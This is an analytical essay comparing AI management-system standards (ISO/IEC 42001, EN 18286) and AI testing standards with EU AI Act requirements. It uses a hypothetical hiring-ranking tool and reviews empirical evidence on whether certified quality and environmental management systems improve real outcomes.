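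For this reason, EN 18286 is not enough for full compliance with the Act. It gives the provider a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers, which concern the management system and its documentation. A market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) could accept that the ranking company runs a proper quality system and still find that its training data violate Article 10. CEN-CENELEC call the standard one of the first building blocks in a larger set.

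The draft does cover applicants, because it defines an "affected person" as anyone the system affects directly or indirectly. It also has an annex on consulting people about fundamental rights. For risks to those rights, a note on verification suggests consulting people who may be affected and the public bodies that enforce the rights, testing in real-world conditions, and getting a review from independent experts. The ranking company would learn much more from these steps than from its own minutes. But the note lists them only as steps that verification "can include", so a provider that takes none of them has not thereby failed a requirement.

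The draft also distinguishes verification from validation, which additionally confirms that the specified requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. A specification that omits disabled applicants should fail validation if the validators notice the omission.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not meant to be harmonised

The European Commission's objections appear in *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards*, slides from a webinar on 30 May 2024. Josep Soler Garrido of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, compared ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 with the Act and found four problems. The standards differ from the Act in their objectives and terms, focus on organisations rather than products, offer guidance where the Act needs requirements, and leave gaps in technical coverage.

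The disagreement over terms is mainly about the word "risk". In the ISO tradition, risk is the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose the ranking tool wrongly ranks 500 people a year lower because they took time off to care for a relative. If the company estimates a 1% chance of a lawsuit costing €200,000, its expected loss is €2,000, and a €30,000 study of the problem looks like a waste of money. The risk measured by harm to applicants is the same whether or not anyone sues.

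*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Joint Research Centre, argues chiefly that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while standards for the Act have to deal with risks to individuals. This criticism is fair to ISO/IEC 23894's general approach but somewhat unfair to ISO/IEC 42001, which does require an organisation to assess consequences for individuals and society. The weakness of ISO/IEC 42001 is that once the ranking company has documented and considered the harm to carers, the company can decide under its own criteria whether to accept the risk.

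The complaint about guidance also applies unevenly. As the brief points out, a document made up only of guidance and recommendations can't support a presumption of conformity, which rules out ISO/IEC 23894. ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, but the freedom it gives organisations to choose their controls is a problem. Smith notes that a harmonised standard may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, and gives selection from a list of controls as an example. "Arbitrary" is a strong word for a choice that the organisation has to justify in writing, but Article 17 doesn't let a provider decide that its risks make incident reporting unnecessary.

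An earlier analysis from the same centre, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), also found gaps but reported that European projects already planned would address many of them. Despite its objections, the 2024 brief accepts that some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 are relevant and that a European standard could refer to them. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex that maps its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse much of its work.

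A standard can be European without being harmonised. In early 2026 CEN and CENELEC circulated ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption as a European standard, but the ETUC newsletter noted that it was "not intended to be harmonised under the AI Act". ISO/IEC 23894 has been a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 23894, since 2024. A buyer therefore can't infer from the letters "EN" on a provider's website that a standard has any effect under the Act.

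The Joint Research Centre's brief also says that risk management requirements in future standards should provide "strong assurance and documented evidence" that the provider has found and dealt with all relevant foreseeable risks, and that the provider should show by testing that its safeguards work. This is much closer to assurance than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. The Centre wants standards to set the criteria by which a provider chooses its accuracy thresholds and proves them suitable, but it does not expect them to prescribe thresholds or safeguards for every system.

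### The case for management systems

That last concession is also the start of a good argument for management-system standards. If a committee can't set one threshold for a ranking tool, a chest X-ray reader and an exam-proctoring system, someone closer to each system has to choose, and it makes sense to regulate how they choose. Coglianese and Lazer made a similar argument about food and chemical plants.

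The argument for management systems is stronger when products change quickly. A test report on version 3 of the ranking tool goes out of date when the company releases version 4. If the company updates its model every month, an outside laboratory that takes six weeks to test a release will always be at least one version behind. A management system covers each new version because the duties to assess, test and approve apply to all of them. This is an advantage for AI, whose methods change faster than a committee can revise a standard.

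Management systems also make particular people responsible. Without one, the ranking company's engineers and legal team might each assume that the other has checked for discrimination. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a designated manager to accept the residual risk. When a rejected applicant complains, an investigator can find out who accepted an 18-point gap and what that person knew at the time. A manager who expects to be questioned may examine the gap more carefully before signing, although a manager can also sign without reading.

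The argument is strongest where a management system works alongside requirements on results, as in the AI Act. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the AI system, and Article 17 requires the provider to organise itself to meet them. Providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance, so they can't pick a convenient limit after seeing the results. But the Act doesn't set the limits, and the standards that would guide the choice are mostly unfinished, including the draft on risk management, prEN 18228. Until they are published, the ranking company has detailed rules for running its organisation but very little guidance on how large a gap is acceptable.

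### The two standards compared

The four questions about object, content, threshold and evidence put the two standards close together.

| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it apply to the organisation or the system? | The organisation, within a scope it chooses | The provider's organisation, for a defined set of AI systems |
| Does it call for activities or properties? | Mainly activities, with a few properties such as data quality | Mainly activities, directed at making each system comply with the AI Act |
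| Who sets the threshold? | The organisation, through its own risk criteria | The Act in general terms, and the provider in detail where no other standard does |
| What evidence counts? | Records, interviews and observation, usually sampled by an outside auditor | Records of the quality system, and evidence that each system meets the legal requirements |

The main difference is who ultimately decides the threshold. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an 18-point gap is acceptable if the company's own criteria allow it. Under EN 18286, the company judges what the law requires, but an authority or a court can overrule that judgement. This protects applicants better, provided someone brings a case and has the data to prove it.

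The international standard is stricter in another respect. A company that wants an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must undergo an outside audit every year, whereas a provider of hiring software can assess itself against EN 18286.

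## What the AI trustworthiness and testing standards require

A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 18286 has to test its AI system, but neither standard explains how to calculate an error rate or how low the rate should be. ISO and IEC have a separate group of documents on the properties of AI systems and how to measure them. These documents deal much more directly with the ranking tool itself, but they give much more guidance on calculating the error rate than on how low it should be.

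### How ISO and IEC define trustworthiness

ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The definition comes from ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 Technical Report. According to the definition's notes, the characteristics that matter vary by sector and product, and include reliability, security, privacy, safety, transparency and accountability.

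The word "verifiable" matters, because even a fair tool isn't trustworthy under this definition until someone can check that it is fair.

"Stakeholders' expectations" is harder to apply. An employer expects the tool to save time, while an applicant expects proper consideration, and the definition doesn't rank the two. Someone has to decide which expectations count and how fully the system must meet them. TR 24028 surveys threats, weaknesses and countermeasures but doesn't settle either question, and its scope explicitly excludes specifying levels of trustworthiness.

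ISO/IEC 25059 goes into more detail. It adapts an older quality model, a structured list of characteristics, from ordinary software to AI. The characteristics include functional correctness (how often the system's outputs are right), robustness (as part of reliability), intervenability (an operator's ability to step in before the system causes harm), and the mitigation of societal and ethical risks.

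According to DIN, Germany's national standards body, the model provides consistent terms for specifying and measuring quality, and a checklist for whether requirements are complete. Suppose the ranking company's specification covers correctness and speed but not intervention. Comparing it with the model would reveal the omission, and the company might add a requirement that recruiters can move any applicant up the ranking. The model doesn't specify how correct the ranking has to be.

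### What each document supplies

The table sorts the main documents by what they give a user. Information on the status of unfinished work comes mostly from Portail Qualité's July 2026 list and the ETUC's February 2026 newsletter.

| What it supplies | Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | ISO/IEC 22989 | AI concepts and terms | Published 2022 |
| Vocabulary | ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality characteristics | Published 2023, revision in progress |
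| Survey | ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Threats to trustworthiness and countermeasures | Published 2020 |
| Measures and management methods | ISO/IEC 5259 series | Data quality | Main parts published, a part on visualisation in ballot in February 2026 |
| Measures and test rules | ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Classification performance | Published 2022, revision in progress |
| Test methods | ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness of neural networks, by formal proof | Published 2023 |
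| Test methods and a duty to set a pass mark | ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Robustness of neural networks, by statistics | Draft, in ballot until April 2026 |
| Test methods | ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing of AI | In development |
| Guidance | ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight | In development |
| Requirements for a system function | ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | International text dated 2026, European version at final draft |

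None of the published documents gives a numerical pass mark for an AI system.

The 5259 series covers data quality. Part 2 sets out measures, and Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality. CEN-CENELEC describe Part 4 as a set of common organisational approaches for organisations of any type or size. Data can score well on a measure and still be flawed. For example, 98% of the ranking company's CV records might include a job title, but the missing 2% might all be foreign titles that the software couldn't parse.

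ISO/IEC 42105 only gives guidance, while ISO/IEC 24970 contains requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 describes the logging functions that AI systems have in common and includes an information model, which is a shared way of structuring the records. ETUC expects the European version to support at least part of Article 12 of the AI Act, which covers record-keeping, if the Commission assesses it favourably.

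### Measuring a shortlist with TS 4213

ISO/IEC TS 4213 specifies ways to measure how well machine learning models classify items. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it without technical changes as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023).

A ranking is not a classification, but a recruiter who opens only the top 40 of 600 files turns it into one, because each applicant is either on the shortlist or not. Suppose two experienced recruiters read all 600 applications and judge 60 people to be qualified. Their verdict serves as the ground truth, the answer that the evaluator treats as correct. The results go into a confusion matrix:

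| | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | 24 true positives (TP) | 16 false positives (FP) | 40 |
| Not shortlisted | 36 false negatives (FN) | 524 true negatives (TN) | 560 |
| Total | 60 | 540 | 600 |

Precision is the share of shortlisted people who are qualified: TP / (TP + FP) = 24/40 = 60%. Recall is the share of qualified people who reach the shortlist: TP / (TP + FN) = 24/60 = 40%. Accuracy is the share of all 600 people the tool classifies correctly: (24 + 524)/600, or about 91%.

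The tool's high accuracy figure is misleading because software that shortlisted nobody would still score 90% by correctly rejecting all 540 unqualified people. TS 4213 therefore advises against using accuracy to compare models unless the classes are reasonably balanced.

Lift is more informative here because it compares the tool's recall with that of a random choice of the same size. Picking 40 of 600 people at random would find about 6.7% of the qualified ones, or four people. The tool found 24, so its lift is 6. An employer would also need to know that recall could not have exceeded 67%, because a shortlist of 40 can't hold all 60 qualified people.

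The gap between women and men in the earlier examples is a difference in recall. If 30 qualified women and 30 qualified men apply, and the tool shortlists nine of the women and 15 of the men, recall is 30% for women and 50% for men. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap runs from about −4 to 44 points. TS 4213 describes several significance tests for deciding whether chance could explain such a difference, including one for small samples. It also warns about running many tests at once. If the company compared 20 independent pairs of groups at the 5% level and no real differences existed, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap (1 − 0.95²⁰).

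### What a provider must do to conform to TS 4213

TS 4213 requires developers to keep test data separate from training data and forbids them from using the test set to adjust the model's settings. These rules prevent a model from scoring well on questions it has effectively seen before. A company comparing two models must test them on the same data, and the test environment must not change during testing.

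However, many of the provisions an applicant would care about are only recommendations. The test data "should be representative of the intended use of the system", so a provider could test on applications for sales jobs, sell the tool to hospitals and still conform. The list of things to report is also a recommendation. It includes the source and size of the test data, how the evaluator established the ground truth and how reliable that ground truth is.

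The wording also leaves room for information to leak between the training and test data. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of software that tells native from non-native Spanish speakers. If recordings of the same person appear in both sets, the software can recognise the voice instead of judging the accent. Similarly, someone who applied for jobs in 2024 and again in 2025 could have one CV in each set. No file appears twice, so the company may well have met the mandatory rule against overlap. The broader provision on leakage would deal with the problem, but it is a recommendation, worded as "should".

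A provider can also largely choose what to measure. One common measure for rankings is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen qualified person above a randomly chosen unqualified one. TS 4213 recommends AUROC where ranked predictions matter, but not where the classes are very unequal in size, and both conditions apply in hiring. It suggests a curve of precision against recall for unequal classes, and a curve based on recall at each possible shortlist length where the user wants to pick a fixed proportion of people. All of these measures are reasonable, and a provider could report whichever makes its tool look best.

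The ground truth can also be biased. TS 4213 mentions Cohen's kappa, a measure of how much judges agree beyond chance. But if both recruiters distrust career breaks, they will agree, and a tool that has learned the same prejudice will get a high score.

### What a formal robustness property states

The 24029 series is about whether a neural network keeps working when conditions change. For the ranking tool, the change might be a typing error, an unusual page layout or a different way of writing dates. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof, and defines four properties, of which stability and sensitivity are the most relevant to a ranking.

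Stability means that the output doesn't change when the input changes within stated limits. In symbols, if f is the network, x is the original input and ε is the largest change allowed, the property is:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

Sensitivity allows the output to move, but only by a limited amount δ:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ.

A claim that holds "for every" input can be proved without testing any of them. Suppose a simple tool gives each applicant a score of 0.6 × skills + 0.4 × experience. An applicant with 0.70 for skills and 0.50 for experience scores 0.62. If differences in page layout can shift each input by up to 0.02, her lowest possible score is 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.60. If the shortlist takes everyone above 0.59, this calculation proves that none of the infinitely many combinations of shifts within those limits can remove her.

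A real network has millions of such steps. One family of methods carries ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer, much as in the calculation above. Any proof such a method produces is sound, but the ranges tend to become wider than the true ones, so it may fail to prove a property that the network does have.

Even a sound proof covers only the changes that someone has described mathematically. "Led a team" and "managed a team" mean nearly the same thing to a recruiter, but the network may represent them with very different numbers, and it may represent two phrases with very different meanings with similar numbers. Formal methods are therefore easier to apply to sensor readings than to CVs.

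### How a statistical method estimates robustness

Statistical methods use a sample of cases to estimate how the network behaves in general. Part 3 of the series, ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers several of these methods.

The simplest measure compares performance under normal and altered conditions. The ranking company could run its system on the 600 CVs in their original layout, then convert them all to two columns and run it again. If recall falls from 40% to 34%, the performance drop is six percentage points.

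Another method tests the response to a specific change and counts the failures. In an example for text, the evaluator randomly swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors and checks whether the output changes. This can reveal a problem that the first method misses. Suppose the two-column layout also puts 24 qualified people on the shortlist, but seven of them have replaced seven of the original 24. Recall is unchanged, but the second method would show that the outcome changed for 14 of the 60 qualified people, a failure rate of 23%.

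A third group of methods estimates how likely the network is to break a robustness property, using sampling techniques designed to find rare failures. ISO/IEC acknowledge that these methods are not sound in the way formal proofs can be, though they explore a wider range of inputs and can produce counterexamples. Even if tests on 10,000 altered CVs reveal no failures, the network may still fail on another one.

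A system can also be robust without being correct. For example, a tool that ranked applicants by date of birth would give the same ranking after any change of layout. The draft measures robustness against the system's existing performance, so the company has to assess separately whether that performance is good.

### A required threshold without a number

The draft of Part 3 goes a step further than TS 4213. For the three methods above, it requires the user to set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the setting, existing knowledge and good practice. A system whose performance drop, failure rate or violation probability is below the threshold "shall be considered robust" for the property under test. For two more mathematical methods, the draft sets no threshold and recommends using the results only to compare networks.

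An assessor can therefore reach a definite verdict. A six-point drop passes if the limit is eight points and fails if it is five. But the draft doesn't specify whether the limit should be five, eight or 25 points. The company only has to justify its choice in its documentation.

Under the draft, the company should normally define its thresholds when it plans the system. If it doesn't, it sets them during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". This is reasonable, because engineers often need a trial run to know what is realistic. But it also means that a company whose prototype shows a 12-point drop can set its limit at 15 points, which the prototype already meets.

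Once the company has set a threshold, the draft makes it harder to ignore, because the company must regularly collect data from real use and check the system against the same threshold. Riskier systems are likely to need more frequent checks. If the company tested the tool on applicants for office jobs and employers then started using it to hire nurses, the new data could show that the tool no longer meets the company's own threshold, which a single test before launch would not reveal.

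### Projects that would bring assessors closer to the system

ISO/IEC 26582, one of two international projects on how to judge an AI system, would set requirements and guidance for assessing functional correctness, using the quality models in ISO/IEC 25059. According to ETUC, national members had until 29 April 2026 to vote on whether to start work on it. An assessor following such a standard would have to check whether the ranking tool puts the right people near the top.

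The project might still leave the pass mark to someone else, such as the provider. The ranking company could state that its tool reaches at least 40% recall when German employers shortlist 40 of 600 applicants for office jobs, and the assessor would check that claim. This approach seems more likely than a fixed minimum for all AI systems, since the project builds on a quality model that contains no numerical values. Employers would still benefit because they could compare independently checked figures from several providers.

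ISO/IEC 42007, which Portail Qualité lists as under development, will give guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. By February 2026, members had approved a committee draft with comments. A scheme sets out what the assessor examines in a particular kind of assessment, which requirements apply and how to check them. The standard won't itself require any particular performance from a ranking tool, but an association of employers could use it to design a hiring software scheme that does.

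The European prEN 18229 series is meant to support the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In February 2026 it had two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. The committee has since reorganized the series so that Part 1 covers logging, Part 2 transparency, Part 3 human oversight and Part 4 accuracy.

The draft of Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* went out for enquiry on 28 May 2026. It requires the AI system itself to be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. This requirement is substantive even without a numerical threshold, because an assessor can run the system and check whether it produces the logs. The provider decides how much traceability the system needs, based partly on the harm that could result. If the harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify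 it and trace its cause. A job applicant who is rejected in March and learns in June that software ranked her could benefit from that rule, but only if the provider counts a lost job as irreversible harm.

Part 3 also covers the system's functions. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) sets out functional requirements that let the responsible person disregard, override or reverse an output, or bring the system to a safe state. In hiring, a recruiter might ignore the ranking, move someone up or reopen a rejected application. The draft also covers testing for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. A company could test for this by planting ten obvious mistakes in a ranking and counting how many the recruiters correct. If they corrected only two, human oversight would be failing even though the override function worked. The German public enquiry on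 Part 3 closed on 7 October 2026.

Part 4 is the least advanced. DIN started the German project for it only on 4 August 2026. The scope of Part 4 covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy, and according to CEN-CENELEC it is not specific to any sector. The European Commission also asked for standards on robustness, which the scope doesn't mention. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to accuracy.

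### The case for leaving thresholds to particular sectors

A committee writing for every sector has good reasons not to set a minimum score. The first is that the same score can describe very different performance. The ranking tool's 60% precision is impressive when only 10% of applicants are qualified, but if 55% were qualified, a random shortlist would do almost as well. A general rule requiring 60% precision would therefore demand far more of a tool in the first case than in the second.

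The relative cost of different mistakes also varies. TS 4213 includes a measure, Fβ, that combines precision (p) and recall (r) and uses β to set how much more recall matters:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × p × r / (β² × p + r)

Suppose the recruiter opens 75 files instead of 40 and finds 30 qualified people instead of 24. Precision falls from 60% to 40%, while recall rises from 40% to 50%. If the two matter equally (β = 1), the longer shortlist is worse, because the score falls from 0.48 to 0.44. If recall matters twice as much (β = 2), the longer shortlist is better, because the score rises from 0.43 to 0.48. More testing can't settle which β is right. A hospital short of nurses might care most about missing qualified people, while a company with one vacancy and one recruiter might care more about wasted interviews. People who know the sector can make that choice better than a committee that also has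 to cover X-ray readers and spam filters.

Fixed pass marks also go out of date. An annex to TS 4213 lists the accuracy of several systems on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, including 63.3% for AlexNet (2012) and 84.4% for EfficientNet-B7 (2019). A pass mark of 60% would have been demanding in 2012 and trivial by 2019. TS 4213 is still under revision four years after publication. A committee responsible for one sector could probably update a single figure faster than an international committee could revise a general standard.

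This argument depends on someone in the sector setting a limit. Functional-safety engineers already set target failure rates for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. ETUC describes the healthcare industry as very active in AI standardisation, and the industry has its own proposed specification on bias. None of the standards and projects described here sets a figure for hiring software. Until an employers' association, a regulator or a standards committee sets one, the company selling the tool chooses it, and that company has the most to lose from a strict limit.

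A general standard could still require more than these do without setting a figure for each sector. It could require providers to use representative test data and to report how reliable the ground truth is, both of which are now only recommended. It could also require every provider to publish its threshold next to its result, since an employer learns very little from a "pass" alone.

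## Whether certified procedures produce better outcomes

None of the AI standards described so far sets how well a ranking tool has to perform, so an employer who picks a certified provider is relying on the provider's procedures to produce a good tool. AI standards are too new to have much of a track record, but factories have used similar standards for quality and the environment for decades, and researchers have studied whether those factories do better than others.

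### Why certified firms may look better anyway

Careful companies may be more eager to get certified, which makes it hard to compare certified companies with uncertified ones. Suppose 100 companies sell ranking tools. Fifty are careful, and their tools have a 6-point gap between qualified men and women. The other fifty are careless, and their tools have a 16-point gap. If 40 of the careful companies and 10 of the careless ones get certified, and certification changes nothing about their tools, the average gap is 8 points among certified companies and 14 among the rest.

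An employer choosing between these companies would still be wise to pick a certified one, because the certificate is a sign of care. But if a government made certification compulsory on the basis of the same figures, all 100 companies would have certificates, the average gap would still be 11 points, and employers could no longer use the certificate to tell the companies apart.

### ISO 9001 and Californian companies

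Levine and Toffel (2008), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, tried to deal with this problem by matching California companies that adopted ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, with similar companies that did not. They studied nearly 1,000 companies in all. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment, payroll and average earnings grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

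Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe. A company may adopt ISO 9001 because its managers are ambitious, or because a large customer has promised orders to certified suppliers. In the second case, the certificate causes growth by winning orders, but the product may be no better than before.

The outcomes also have little to do with product quality. If the results carried over to hiring software, an employer could expect a certified provider to stay in business longer, but would learn nothing about the quality of its shortlists. The outcome closest to harm to job applicants is workplace injury, where the improvement was small. It would be unfair to fault ISO 9001 for this, though, because the standard is about meeting customers' requirements rather than workplace safety.

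### ISO 14001 and clean-air law

ISO 14001, launched in 1996, is the equivalent standard for environmental management. A plant has to review its environmental practices, write and carry out an action plan, assign responsibilities and plan how to correct problems. It must commit to obeying environmental law, but it can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, tested whether certified plants obey the law more. They studied 3,709 US facilities that were major sources of air pollution, 151 of which had ISO 14001 certificates by December 2001. For each facility, they calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as out of compliance with clean-air rules. This is a good measure because government officials, rather than the plants or their certifiers, decided who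 was breaking the rules.

The two political scientists then used a two-step model. The first step estimates how likely each plant was to join, based on its size, emissions, inspections, earlier compliance and other facts. The second estimates how much time the plant spent out of compliance, based on whether it was certified, and corrects for unmeasured factors that could affect both joining and compliance. They concluded that certification reduced the time out of compliance by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 52 days.

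Plants with mixed compliance records in 1995 and 1996 were the most likely to get certified. Plants that had always complied were among the least likely, as were plants that had never complied. The simple explanation that good firms are the ones that get certified therefore doesn't fit this case very well.

The result still depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Potoski and Prakash report that certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time on average and uncertified plants 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. The other three weeks of the estimated effect come from the model, which estimates how the certified plants would have behaved without certification. One version assumes that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to become certified. Potoski and Prakash argue that this is reasonable because clean-air rules mostly govern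 equipment and reporting, and seldom set the amount a plant may emit. But a heavy polluter might also have a more complicated permit, and so more ways to break it. The researchers say that the result doesn't depend on this assumption, although without it the model relies on another one, about the statistical distribution of the unmeasured factors.

The study has other weaknesses. The researchers had no data on which other voluntary programmes the plants had joined, so those programmes may have caused improvements attributed to ISO 14001. Some plants may have received their certificates only towards the end of the two years. A plant could also be out of compliance for breaching a procedural requirement of its permit, so less time out of compliance doesn't necessarily mean cleaner air. Their companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords*, examined pollution itself at more than 3,000 facilities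 and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than uncertified ones.

This is fairly good evidence that a management system can help a firm meet requirements that someone else sets and enforces. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that ISO 14001 would work as well if the mandatory rules were weaker. That matters for the ranking company, which has no official limit on its gap and no inspector measuring it.

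### Plants that certify without changing much

Two plants can hold the same certificate even if one uses its environmental plan every day and the other updates the file shortly before the auditor arrives. Aravind and Christmann (2011) examined this difference, which they call decoupling. They compared the environmental performance of certified and uncertified facilities, and separated the certified ones by how well they had implemented the standard.

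Overall, the study found no significant difference in performance between certified and uncertified facilities. Facilities that had implemented the standard well performed better than uncertified ones, but those that had implemented it poorly did not. The certificate alone was therefore a poor guide to performance, because outsiders can't tell from it how well a facility has implemented the standard.

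Selection is a problem here as well, since the plants chose how thoroughly to implement the standard. Good managers may both run a proper management system and keep pollution low, and they might have kept it low without ISO 14001. The lack of a significant difference also does not prove that certification has no effect on average. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that certification alone is enough to reduce pollution.

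It is also hard to reconcile with the more favourable findings of Potoski and Prakash, and the wider literature is inconclusive. *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017) selected the 94 of 2,796 possibly relevant papers that met its standards and counted how many found a positive effect on each outcome.

| Outcome | Papers that covered it | Share that found a positive effect |
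|---|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | 14 | 100% |
| Rigour and effectiveness of environmental practices | 20 | 95% |
| Energy and resource use | 13 | 92% |
| Waste | 19 | 84% |
| Environmental performance in general | 14 | 71% |
| Air pollution | 16 | 63% |
| Water contamination | 6 | 33% |

These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. Most of the papers (81%) measured environmental impact through someone's perception, often an environmental manager's, and only 14% used databases of actual releases. A manager who introduced ISO 14001 will probably report that it worked. Only 17% of the papers dealt with this kind of bias, and only nine of the 94 followed plants over time. Counting papers also ignores the size of each effect and the quality of each study, and the figure for water rests on two positive papers out of six. Boiral and colleagues themselves call the literature's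 results predictable and optimistic.

The same could easily happen with AI certification. A survey of compliance managers at certified AI companies would be cheap to run and would probably produce encouraging percentages, but an employer couldn't learn from it whether the companies' tools had become fairer.

### When the law requires planning

Studying firms that had no choice also reduces the selection problem. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals, which left plants to set their own goals for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, including plants in states without such rules. She found that plants subject to the rules cut their total toxic releases by more than other plants did and were more likely to act to reduce pollution at source.

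I find it hard to explain this away as good firms volunteering, because the state made the decision.

The states, however, did choose whether to pass a planning law. A state that passes one may also inspect more often or have more politically active residents, and either could reduce pollution without any plans.

The data can also overstate improvement. Plants report their own releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register, and only have to report a chemical if they use more than a threshold amount. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds and a plant cuts its use from 10,500 to 9,900, all its releases of that chemical disappear from the register, though the real improvement is small. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the research project behind Bennear's paper, estimate that plants falling below the threshold could account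 for up to 40% of the observed decline in Massachusetts, one of the states with a planning law.

Even so, that would leave at least 60% of the Massachusetts decline, and plants elsewhere could fall below the federal thresholds too. Bennear's result is probably the best evidence here that requiring firms to plan can improve outcomes even when nobody sets them a target. But a plant can count its chemicals in pounds, and it often saves money by wasting less. A provider that finds a 15-point gap between men and women may have no financial reason to reduce it.

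### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

All of this assumes that auditors report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants must have outside auditors measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants normally choose and pay the auditors, so an auditor who reports a violation risks losing a client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to run a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups, one of which carried on as usual. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. Because the groups were random, the results can't be due to better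 plants choosing the stricter audits.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). According to independent measurements, 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

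The trial is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can determine what they report, and that honest audits can change what firms do. Its main limitation is that the researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. The audits also went to a regulator who could punish plants for exceeding legal limits, and without that enforcement, accurate audits might not have reduced pollution at all.

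Certifiers of management systems also work for clients who choose and pay them. They may be more reliable than the Gujarat auditors, because accreditation bodies supervise them and they have reputations to protect. But an accreditation body mostly checks how a certifier works, and a second auditor who disagrees with the first about whether a risk review was adequate may just have a different opinion. Repeating a check is more useful when the result is a number. A second laboratory could run the same version of the ranking tool on the same CVs and should get the same gap, so the repeat measurements used in Gujarat would be easier to apply to software than to chimney emissions.

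### The PIP breast implants

An honest auditor can still miss a fraud. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants under EU rules that let a manufacturer obtain approval based on its quality system and design documents. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, acting as the notified body, approved PIP's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times, always with notice, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested.

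In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheaper silicone instead of the approved medical material. Several hundred thousand women worldwide had received the company's implants. PIP had hidden the evidence before TÜV Rheinland's visits, and a French court later sentenced PIP's founder to prison for fraud.

PIP didn't follow its procedure, so the case doesn't prove that procedures don't work, though it is sometimes cited as proof. The failure was that an audit of the quality system gave no reliable warning of this. A laboratory could have exposed the fraud by analysing the gel in a few implants from a hospital shelf, and an auditor could have done so by comparing the amount of approved silicone PIP bought with the number of implants it sold. We can't infer from one scandal how often such audits fail, since many manufacturers of safe devices went through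 the same process.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the EU's old medical device rules to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, although they did have to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The current rules require unannounced audits at least once every five years, with tests on samples. The AI Act requires nothing similar for the ranking company, because providers of hiring tools assess themselves. If the company falsely told employers that it had retrained its model on balanced data, an auditor checking its documents might well not notice.

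### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool itself for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 32% of women, the ratio for women is 0.64. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, though US regulators use four-fifths as a rule of thumb. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.64 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although the result could help someone sue under ordinary discrimination law.

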